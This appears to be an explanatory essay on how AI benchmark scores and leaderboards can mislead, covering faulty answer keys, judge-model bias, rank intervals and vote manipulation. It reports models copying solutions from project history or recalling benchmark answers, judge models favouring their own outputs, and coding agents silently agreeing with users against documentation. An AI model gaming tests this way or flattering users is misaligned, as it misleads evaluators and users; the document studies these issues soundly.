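A faulty key can also reward a system for having seen the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies may train on them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got two other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to reproduce details of solutions from memory.

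OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher found 200 faulty tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete repairs could pass. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

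OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because its programming tool Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in a published comparison by Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on other tests. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for a different reason: some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history.

Experts writing new questions in their own field make mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists and asked for numerical answers wherever possible, partly to avoid errors by a judge model. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in each case. Its final score, with web search available, was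 49 out of 50. After the final runs, the researchers also found two questions that did not fully specify a convention, and they widened the answer key to accept the conventions the systems had used.

If reviewers correct the answer key by checking the top system's answers that were marked wrong, they can miss errors that the system shares with the key, because those answers were marked right. Checking a sample of the answers marked right would help find these errors.

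An error in the answer key affects systems differently. It takes marks from systems that answer correctly and may give marks to systems that make a common mistake. For example, the key to a 100-question test might contain a common mistake on ten questions. System A avoids the mistake and answers 94 questions correctly, including all ten. System B makes the mistake every time and answers 80 correctly. Under the faulty key, A scores 84 and B scores 90.

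### Changing the parts of a combined score

Many rankings combine several tests into an index, so someone has to choose the tests and their weights. When one test replaces another, the index changes by

**weight of the test × (score on the new test − score on the old test)**

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026. The Decoder reports that Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the current version weights three tests equally. If the June version did the same, Codex must have scored about 33 points higher on the new test than on the old one. Artificial Analysis had good reason to replace the test, but a reader who saw only the index could easily have concluded that Codex had improved.

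Equal weights are simple and easy to defend, but they are a judgement about what matters. Someone who uses a coding tool mainly to ask questions about existing code might give most of the weight to the score for that task. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate scores, so readers can apply their own weights.

Rankings do not always depend on such choices. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, studied whether models speak differently when asked for their own view than when asked what experts think. They put 104 topics to eight models in five forms each and combined three main measures:

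- **Own-view phrases:** how much more often the model attributes a view to itself, for example with "I think", when asked for its own position.
- **Own-view content:** how much the share of sentences that express the model's own position grows.
- **Change in meaning:** how far the answer as a whole moves when the model gets the question about experts instead of a neutral one.

The published rule weights these measures at 20%, 50% and 30%, then adds a bonus for models that take the same position across different forms of the question.

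| Model | Own-view phrases | Own-view content | Change in meaning | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
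| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Liu and Ren tried six other ways of combining the measures, including equal weights and no bonus. The same four models ranked highest and the same two lowest every time. If one system is ahead of another on every measure, no set of positive weights can reverse their order. In the table, the top four lead the rest on both own-view measures, and only the change in meaning ranks the models differently. If the two own-view measures kept their published ratio, the change in meaning would need almost nine tenths of the total weight for Qwen3-Next to reach the top four.

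The order within the top three is much less certain. DeepSeek ranks first under every combined rule, but Gemma ranks first on own-view content alone, and the three models' uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. Liu and Ren therefore decline to name a winner.

Liu and Ren's check varies little besides the weights. Every version uses the same answers, collected once for each prompt, and the same two judge models. The check also doesn't show whether a high score is good. Liu and Ren regard their measure as a tendency that can be too strong or too weak. They warn against using it to rank models by quality, because a medical assistant would be worse if it offered personal opinions about drug interactions.

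### Who applies the rubric

Testers can use a program to check a number or run code, but not to judge whether advice is kind or a summary is fair. They increasingly leave such decisions to a judge model, whose marks depend partly on how they word its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* had a judge model mark the answers of four other models under five wordings of the same instructions. It then compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is approximately (1 + tau) / 2.

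| Task | Average tau | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers about a text (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 59 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.64 | 82 |
| Conversation in an assigned character | 0.80 | 90 |
| Conversation about given topics (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 92 |
| Everyday conversation (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 100 |

Chance alone would put half of the pairs in the same order, so the ranking for correctness was barely better than random. GPT-4o ranked from first to third, depending on the wording. The other four tasks were much more stable, so the figure of 0.18 should not be generalized to all judge models. Models that are nearly tied also change places easily, and each task used only 100 answers.

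Some of the wordings may not be equivalent. In another rubric, the criterion in one version is that a response is "understandable", while in the paraphrase it is that the response is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. Human annotators gave the pairs of instructions an average of 76 out of 100 for having the same meaning. But human markers were also much more consistent than judge models when the wording varied. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement across the different wordings was 0.80 for human markers and between 0.24 and 0.40 for judge models, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. Judge models reached 0.89 when the wording stayed the same.

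Changing the wording changed a judge's marks for individual answers but hardly affected how well its marks matched human marks overall. The paper recommends using several wordings and keeping a mark only if more than half of them produce it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human marks from about 0.44 for the best single wording to 0.63. Part of the gain probably comes from dropping answers with no majority mark, which are likely to be the hardest to mark. On the other two datasets, most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers put those answers back with an average mark.

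Judge models can also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models answer questions and mark one another's answers. The judges did not give overall impressions. They decided whether an answer met particular criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a specific software test. Since a program could check these criteria, the researchers knew when a judge was wrong. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

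**how often a judge passes its own failures / how often it passes the failures of unrelated models**

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming test, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. It judged 97% of all criteria correctly, but its few mistakes were heavily in its own favour. On the test of simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and few were clearly different from 1. Precise criteria therefore do not guarantee fair marking, and the size of the bias depends on the task and the judge.

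Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, a medical conversation test with 5,000 cases and human-written criteria. They compared each judge with the majority vote of five models and corrected for the judge's general strictness. The table shows how two systems' scores moved under three judges, on a 100-point scale.

| Judge model | GPT-5's score | Claude Sonnet 4.5's score | GPT-5's lead over Claude |
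|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −12.5 | −6.9 | −5.6 |

Replacing GPT-5 with the small Gemma model as judge would change the gap between the two systems by 8.2 points. Most of that change comes from Gemma, which has no obvious reason to favor either system but scores both far lower than the panel does. Gemma also gave its own answers almost 11 extra points, while some judges, including one of Meta's Llama models, did not favor their own. The reference standard is a vote among models, and no doctors marked these answers, so these differences are not errors in the usual sense.

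A panel of judges from different companies reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A tester can also exclude any judge from the same model family as a system being compared, and have people grade a sample of the answers.

### What written definitions can fix

If a rubric uses a vague word, each marker has to guess what it means. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, tested how much definitions help in a related task, placing political parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. Gemini and Grok first saw only the names of each scale's two ends, and in a later round they also saw a written definition. On the 187 placements that both models made in both rounds, the average gap between their scores narrowed from 2.81 points to 2.50, and the correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. In a larger check with eight models, the gap narrowed from 2.43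 points to 2.12.

The improvement is modest but consistent, and some scores changed a lot. Without a definition, one model gave the Israeli party Likud +4 for commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because Israel holds elections. It gave −3 once the definition made clear that the scale also covers how a party uses power. Gara regards this as a correction, but notes that two models can also agree because a definition has pushed both towards the same error. The project still lacks the independent check needed to distinguish a correction from a shared error.

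Definitions did not reduce some of the widest disagreements. When nine models rated whether the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham supports or opposes its country's regime, five put it at −9 or −10 and four at +7 or higher. Their answers agreed that the group had overthrown the old government and now ran the country, but differed on which government counted as "the regime". An average near zero would have matched none of the ratings. Gara reports such cases as ranges, because choosing one reading is itself a political judgement. An audit that scores chatbots for "balance" on a disputed subject may face the same problem, and could report a separate score for each reading.

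### Fixing the rubric in advance

A tester who chooses the rubric after seeing the answers can determine which system wins, even unintentionally. Two options each for refusals, weights, borderline answers and the judge already give 16 possible rubrics, and in a close comparison some of them will probably favour each system. Writing the rubric before the test prevents this, and makes the tester settle questions such as how heavily to penalise a wrong answer while nobody knows which system will benefit. Trying the rubric on answers from systems outside the comparison can reveal problems like the extra formatting marks around GPT-4's code.

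But a rubric fixed in advance can still be wrong. If the 2023 study had registered its 500 primes beforehand, the result would have been just as misleading. Chandra and colleagues were right to correct their key after the runs, because keeping the original would have penalized correct answers. The plan should therefore state how the tester will handle errors in the key. A fair procedure would be to let reviewers who don't know which system would benefit decide on each correction, then to apply it to every system and publish the scores under both keys.

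Publishing the questions and answers before a test also means that companies can train their models on them. A tester can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the rubric and key before the test and releasing the files afterwards, so that anyone can confirm the tester did not change them. The plan should also name an exact version of the judge model, ideally an open-weight one that the tester has saved, because an alias could switch to a different version halfway through and change the marking.

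A wrong answer has different consequences for a quiz player and a nurse, so they can reasonably rank the same systems differently. A tester cannot settle what users should value, but can choose one main rubric in advance, name its intended users, and list a few alternatives to try alongside it. If the tester also publishes every answer with its marks, readers who disagree with the rubric can rescore the answers themselves.

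## From a difference in scores to a ranking

Readers of a comparison usually want to know which product to choose. Which?, a British consumer organisation, published one for that purpose in November 2025. It asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and Which? combined the ratings into a score out of 100. According to TechRound, Perplexity scored 71, Google's AI Overviews 70, Gemini 69, Microsoft's Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55.

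### Five premises of a product ranking

Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Perplexity because of these scores is relying on five premises.

| Premise | How it can fail | What one audit can do |
|---|---|---|
| The gap exceeds the error | New questions or a second run would reverse it | Test it, given enough questions and some repeats |
| The order holds across frames, rubrics and access routes | Another reasonable method puts B first | Test it for the methods it includes |
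| The systems tested are the ones now served | The provider has changed or replaced them | Check it only while the test is running |
| The tasks match the buyer's use | The buyer does something else with the product | Describe the tasks, so that buyers can compare them with their own |
| Omitted qualities do not outweigh the gap | The winner is too slow, costly or risky | Measure some of them, but not decide what they are worth |

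Readers can roughly check the first premise from the published scores. If *s* is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between two tools' scores, the paired margin for 40 questions is 1.96 × *s* / √40. Perplexity's one-point lead over AI Overviews would exceed this margin only if *s* were below about 3.2 points. Expert ratings of individual answers almost certainly vary more than that, so the lead is too small to show that Perplexity is better. Meta AI's nine-point gap behind ChatGPT would exceed the margin for any *s* up to 29, so its last place is probably real, at least for questions like these.

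The second premise covers more conditions than most auditors have time to test. In the Stanford comparison, for example, the API and chat rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52. The third premise can become false soon after publication. In the start-up audit, two models swapped first place within five weeks.

A later test of shopping advice gave a very different order, with Perplexity coming last after it had come first in the Which? test. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The tasks differed and a year had passed, so either the third premise or the fourth may have failed. Either way, the 2025 order would have misled a shopper who relied on it.

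The fifth premise depends on what the buyer values. Suppose an office sends 10,000 requests a month. System A answers 84% correctly at 3 cents each, and system B answers 79% correctly at 1 cent each. A costs $200 more per month and makes 500 fewer errors, which is 40 cents per error avoided. The extra cost is worthwhile if each error wastes ten minutes of someone's time, but not if nobody acts on the answers. If A's terms don't allow the office to send it confidential files, higher accuracy doesn't make up for that.

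### Rank intervals

A table can show how much the data leave open by giving each system a rank interval instead of a single place. One system is reliably above another if its lead exceeds the margin of error, preferably calculated from paired differences. The interval then follows from counting:

**best place = 1 + number of systems reliably above it**

**worst place = total number of systems − number reliably below it**

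Suppose five systems score 84, 82, 81, 79 and 65, and a gap must exceed six points to count as reliable.

| Score | Systems reliably above | Systems reliably below | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 82 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 81 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 79 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 65 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The first four systems share places 1 to 4 because the largest gap between them is five points. The fifth is at least 14 points behind each of them, so its place is certain at this threshold.

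Real tables often do not divide neatly into groups. If the same six-point threshold applied to the Which? scores, Perplexity would be reliably above ChatGPT, which trails it by seven points, but AI Overviews would not be, because its lead is exactly six. Perplexity's interval would be 1–4, ChatGPT's 2–5, Meta AI's 6, and each of the other three tools' 1–5. AI Overviews would be tied with both Perplexity and ChatGPT, although those two would not be tied with each other. Dividing the tools into a "top group" and a "bottom group" would hide these overlapping ties.

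In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) extend the method to leaderboards that cover many tasks. On each task, they compare every pair of models with a paired test and count each model's reliable wins and losses, correcting for the number of comparisons. With five models, each has four rivals, so the method counts any reliable losses for a model only if the smallest of its four p-values is below 0.025 / 4, or about 0.006. The same rule applies separately to wins.

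A common alternative is to resample the data many times and record how each model's rank varies. In simulations where some models were exactly tied, the resulting rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the counting method. Resampling tends to put tied models in an order the data do not support.

The second step combines the tasks to predict the range in which a model will rank on a new task. For a leaderboard of 51 datasets, the method sorts the model's 51 best places and takes the 13th from the top, then sorts its 51 worst places and takes the 13th from the bottom. At Neuhof and Benjamini's settings, the method guarantees only that the prediction will be right at least 45% of the time. In simulations with independent, untied models, the prediction was right 73% to 99% of the time.

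More data on each task may not narrow this interval much, because some of its width comes from real differences between tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, which is a formal version of the fourth premise. A buyer with unusual work can't rely on this assumption.

On a well-known test of academic knowledge, the method found several distinct groups among 15 models in high school macroeconomics but could not separate any of them in abstract algebra. An average over all 57 subjects would have hidden that difference. The method can also support a firmer conclusion than an average. On a leaderboard of 44 programs that make predictions from tables of data, the average placed one version of a simple technique called KNN above five other programs, but the rank intervals showed that every version of KNN consistently ranked at the bottom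 across the datasets.

Neuhof and Benjamini also applied the first step to about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Of 45 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, in first place, had an interval containing a single rank. The intervals for the next seven all fell between ranks 2 and 8, so almost any of them could have been second.

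### How few votes can change the leader

Sites like Chatbot Arena turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength θ and sets

**probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))**

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and ranks the systems by strength.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the votes that most influenced the ranking, then reversed or deleted as few as possible to change the leader.

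| Set of comparisons | Votes | Reversed to change the leader | Deleted to change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 3 | 5 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 25 | 50 |
| WebDev Arena (web programming) | 10,501 | 12 | 179 |
| MT-Bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 46 | 92 |

On the three arenas, reversing well under 1% of the votes was enough to change the leader. In an earlier paper, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed Chatbot Arena's leader by deleting 0.003% of the votes. Both papers found that MT-Bench's ranking was harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-Bench uses expert judges and carefully written questions. They also found that rankings are easier to change when scores are closer, so a clearer lead at the top may be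 part of the reason.

Reversing three votes in 57,477 was enough to change the leader because the top two systems were almost tied, which a rank interval would also have shown. This does not mean that ordinary noise keeps changing the leader, because the researchers chose the votes that would most affect the ranking. When they changed votes at random, the overall order barely moved. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower system had to overtake the higher one by enough to separate their error bars. This took about 13 times as many changes on average.

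The worst case still matters when someone has a reason to cause it. A company that would gain publicity from first place needs only a few well-chosen votes to take it if it is nearly tied with the leader. A leaderboard's operator can also change the order unintentionally by removing a retired model and all its votes. In the Chatbot Arena sample, removing the most influential model moved 28 others by up to ten places.

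### When the order depends on the prompt

A leaderboard that averages over different kinds of work can mislead a buyer even if its rankings are statistically secure. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* compares ten models using Chatbot Arena votes sorted by type of request. Grok-4 came last for complex programming requests and first for creative ones, and in each case the 95% interval for its rank contained only that place. Qwen-Max came second for the programming requests and ninth for the creative ones.

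Amazon's Nova Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick changed rank much less, placing between seventh and tenth in all ten categories. But some of these ranks are less certain than others, since Nova's interval for problem-solving requests runs from first to tenth. Where the intervals overlap this much, the paper suggests choosing a model by cost or speed.

Counting how often a ranking changes can exaggerate how unstable it is. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single small alteration to the prompt changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, and the mildest alterations changed it in about half of the tasks. But when the prompts included worked examples, the orders before and after these mild alterations had a correlation of about 0.95. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models gives a Spearman's correlation of 0.94, so many of the changes were probably swaps between models whose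 scores were nearly equal. Hua and colleagues found that better scoring also removes some of this instability.

A ranking also depends on who chooses the prompts. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 reasonable prompts on each of 11 tasks. By giving one model its best prompts and the others their worst, they could put any of the six first, including the one that normally came last. That would require a tester who controls every prompt and wants a particular winner. In a more realistic case, where a developer picks the best prompts for its own model and leaves the others on their defaults, one model rose from fifth to third.

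### The case for comparing anyway

Buyers have to choose, and without test results they will probably choose by price, habit or advertising. A rank interval guards against false claims of superiority, but a buyer only needs the choice that looks best on the available evidence. Suppose A leads B by two points and the standard error of the gap is three. If nothing else favours either system, there is about a 75% chance that A is really better. A buyer who can have either at the same price should take A, even though the evidence is too weak for a careful report to rank A first. If A costs twice as much, a possible two-point advantage is a weak reason to pay the difference.

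A regulator deciding which of five products to inspect first loses little by starting with the one that scored worst, even if the gap in scores is uncertain. Publicly naming a product as unsafe requires a gap well beyond the margin of error, because it can harm a company that did nothing wrong.

Useful tests can also be very cheap. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) sends a fixed set of prompts to dozens of models. The simple tests cost a median of three cents per model, and the tests of programming agents cost about two dollars per configuration.

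In one test, Parikh asked 45 models to agree or disagree with a choice, such as naming a cat Luna, phrasing it first as a neutral question and then as a statement ending in "right?". The effect of the ending on agreement ranged from +32 to −32 percentage points, depending on the model. Within each developer's line of models, the effect went from positive to negative over successive releases. OpenAI's models, for example, went from +4 to −28 points. Two models released during the study fitted the trend.

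The programming test separated products even more sharply. Users insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, and Parikh counted how often the agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. Anthropic's Claude Code did this in none of its six replies and OpenAI's Codex in all six. A split that extreme would be very unlikely if the two behaved alike, but each product's six replies came from only two scenarios, repeated three times each. The surrounding software also mattered, since Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six replies in Google's own tool and in all six in another.

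Parikh acknowledges that each behaviour was tested with essentially one wording. This is a serious limitation, because replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement above the neutral level in all 45 models. But the test costs a few cents, so it is easy to repeat with other wordings. A buyer can also rerun it after each release and add questions from their own work, which addresses the third and fourth premises.

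Large differences in scores can persist through many changes of method. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) scored 19,928 pieces of writing by 18 models for stiff, repetitive prose, often called "AI slop". The score combined four measures: excessive length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock phrases. Mistral Large had the worst score, 40.6, and Kimi K2.6 the best, 21.1. *SlopBench* then tested 500 random sets of weights for the four measures. Mistral Large stayed worst in 97% of them and Kimi K2.6 stayed best in 58%, but none kept all 18 models in their original order.

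Resampling the writing tasks gave a similar result, with only Mistral Large's place certain. The claim that Mistral Large scored worst is therefore much safer than the claim that Kimi K2.6 scored best, and any claim about which model came seventh is close to worthless.

Reweighting is limited because it keeps the same four measures. The project's website uses a different formula, which gives 40% of the weight to visitors' votes, and its ranking has a correlation of only 0.21 with the paper's. The website ranks Gemini 3.5 Flash worst, while the paper places it tenth from the bottom. This disagreement is weak evidence against the finding on Mistral Large, because there were too few votes to separate most models. Fifteen of the 18 vote ratings fell within the range expected by chance if all the models were equally sloppy. Roongta and colleagues also accessed Mistral Large through a reseller,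 so their result describes the system that the reseller served.

### When a bounded ordering is justified

These results support a claim stronger than "the outputs differed" but weaker than "this product is better". This claim, a bounded ordering, ranks A above B only under the conditions tested. It is justified when A leads by more than the margin of error in every one of those conditions and the report names them. It covers only the combinations the tester tried, not the whole set U that matters to users.

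The example below uses a margin of six points in every condition.

| Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, first wording | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| API, second wording | 81 | 72 | 83 |
| Chat product, first wording | 80 | 71 | 72 |
| Chat product, second wording | 78 | 70 | 77 |

A leads B by eight to ten points in all four rows, so the report can rank A above B for these two wordings and two routes. It can't rank A against C, because C is ahead in the second row. C scores higher than B in all four rows, but by more than six points in only two. The report can state that pattern, but C has not met the standard for ranking it above B.

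This gives a partial order, in which some pairs have a winner and others do not. A reader choosing only between A and B has an answer, but ranking all three systems would add a claim about A and C that the data do not support.

The rule is strict and will miss some real differences. Suppose A's true lead is eight points in all four conditions, with independent errors and a standard error of three points in each. A would then clear the six-point margin in all four only about 31% of the time. With a true lead of 15 points, it would do so about 99% of the time. The rule therefore works best for large gaps, such as the one in the Canadian audit, where Gemini's rate of harmful content exceeded Claude's by about 60 percentage points both through the API and in the web apps.

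A tester could also satisfy the rule too easily by trying only one condition, or by dropping an awkward one after the test. Choosing the conditions beforehand prevents the tester from dropping any later, and naming them in the claim lets readers notice if only one was tried.

### The record and the wording

Nobody can check a bounded ordering without a record of how the tester obtained it.

| Item | What to keep |
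|---|---|
| Dates | Start and end of every run, including repeats |
| Identifiers | The model name requested, the name returned, and any version code or fingerprint |
| Access route | API or chat product, the host or reseller, account plan and country |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, tools, memory and output limits, with a note of which were defaults |
| Prompts | The full text, including any instructions the tester added, and the order of questions |
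| Rubric | The marking rule, answer key, weights and exact judge model, with the date the tester fixed them |
| Raw outputs | Every answer with its marks |
| Failures | Refusals, errors, timeouts, cut-off answers and retries, and how the score counted each |

Roongta and colleagues published the prompts, outputs and scoring program for *SlopBench*, so anyone who runs the program gets the same scores. But the combined file doesn't record the times, randomness settings or seeds for each run, so nobody can repeat the original run exactly. The researchers plan to record the dates, provider settings, failed requests and a hash of each output.

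Failures need particular care because some systems may fail more often than others. *SlopBench* was missing 232 of its intended outputs, 217 of them from two models. One of the two, GPT-5.6 Luna, was missing more than a quarter of its workplace messages. When the researchers ranked the models using only the tasks that all 18 had completed, seven models in the middle of the table changed places, while the top and bottom stayed the same.

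The wording of a claim should keep the limits that the record makes visible. A headline writer could easily turn the consumer test from the start of this section into "Perplexity is the best AI assistant, and ChatGPT is one of the worst". The present tense implies that the result still holds, "best" treats a one-point lead as real, and "AI assistant" extends 40 questions to everything people do with these products. MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) gives the date of the announcement, and the published scores supply the rest. If the record identifies the versions, accounts and settings, the writer should add those too. A dated version could read:

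In a test that Which? announced on 18 November 2025, experts rated six AI tools' answers to 40 consumer questions. Meta AI scored lowest, with 55 out of 100, nine points below ChatGPT, the next lowest. Perplexity scored highest, with 71, but three other tools were within three points of it.
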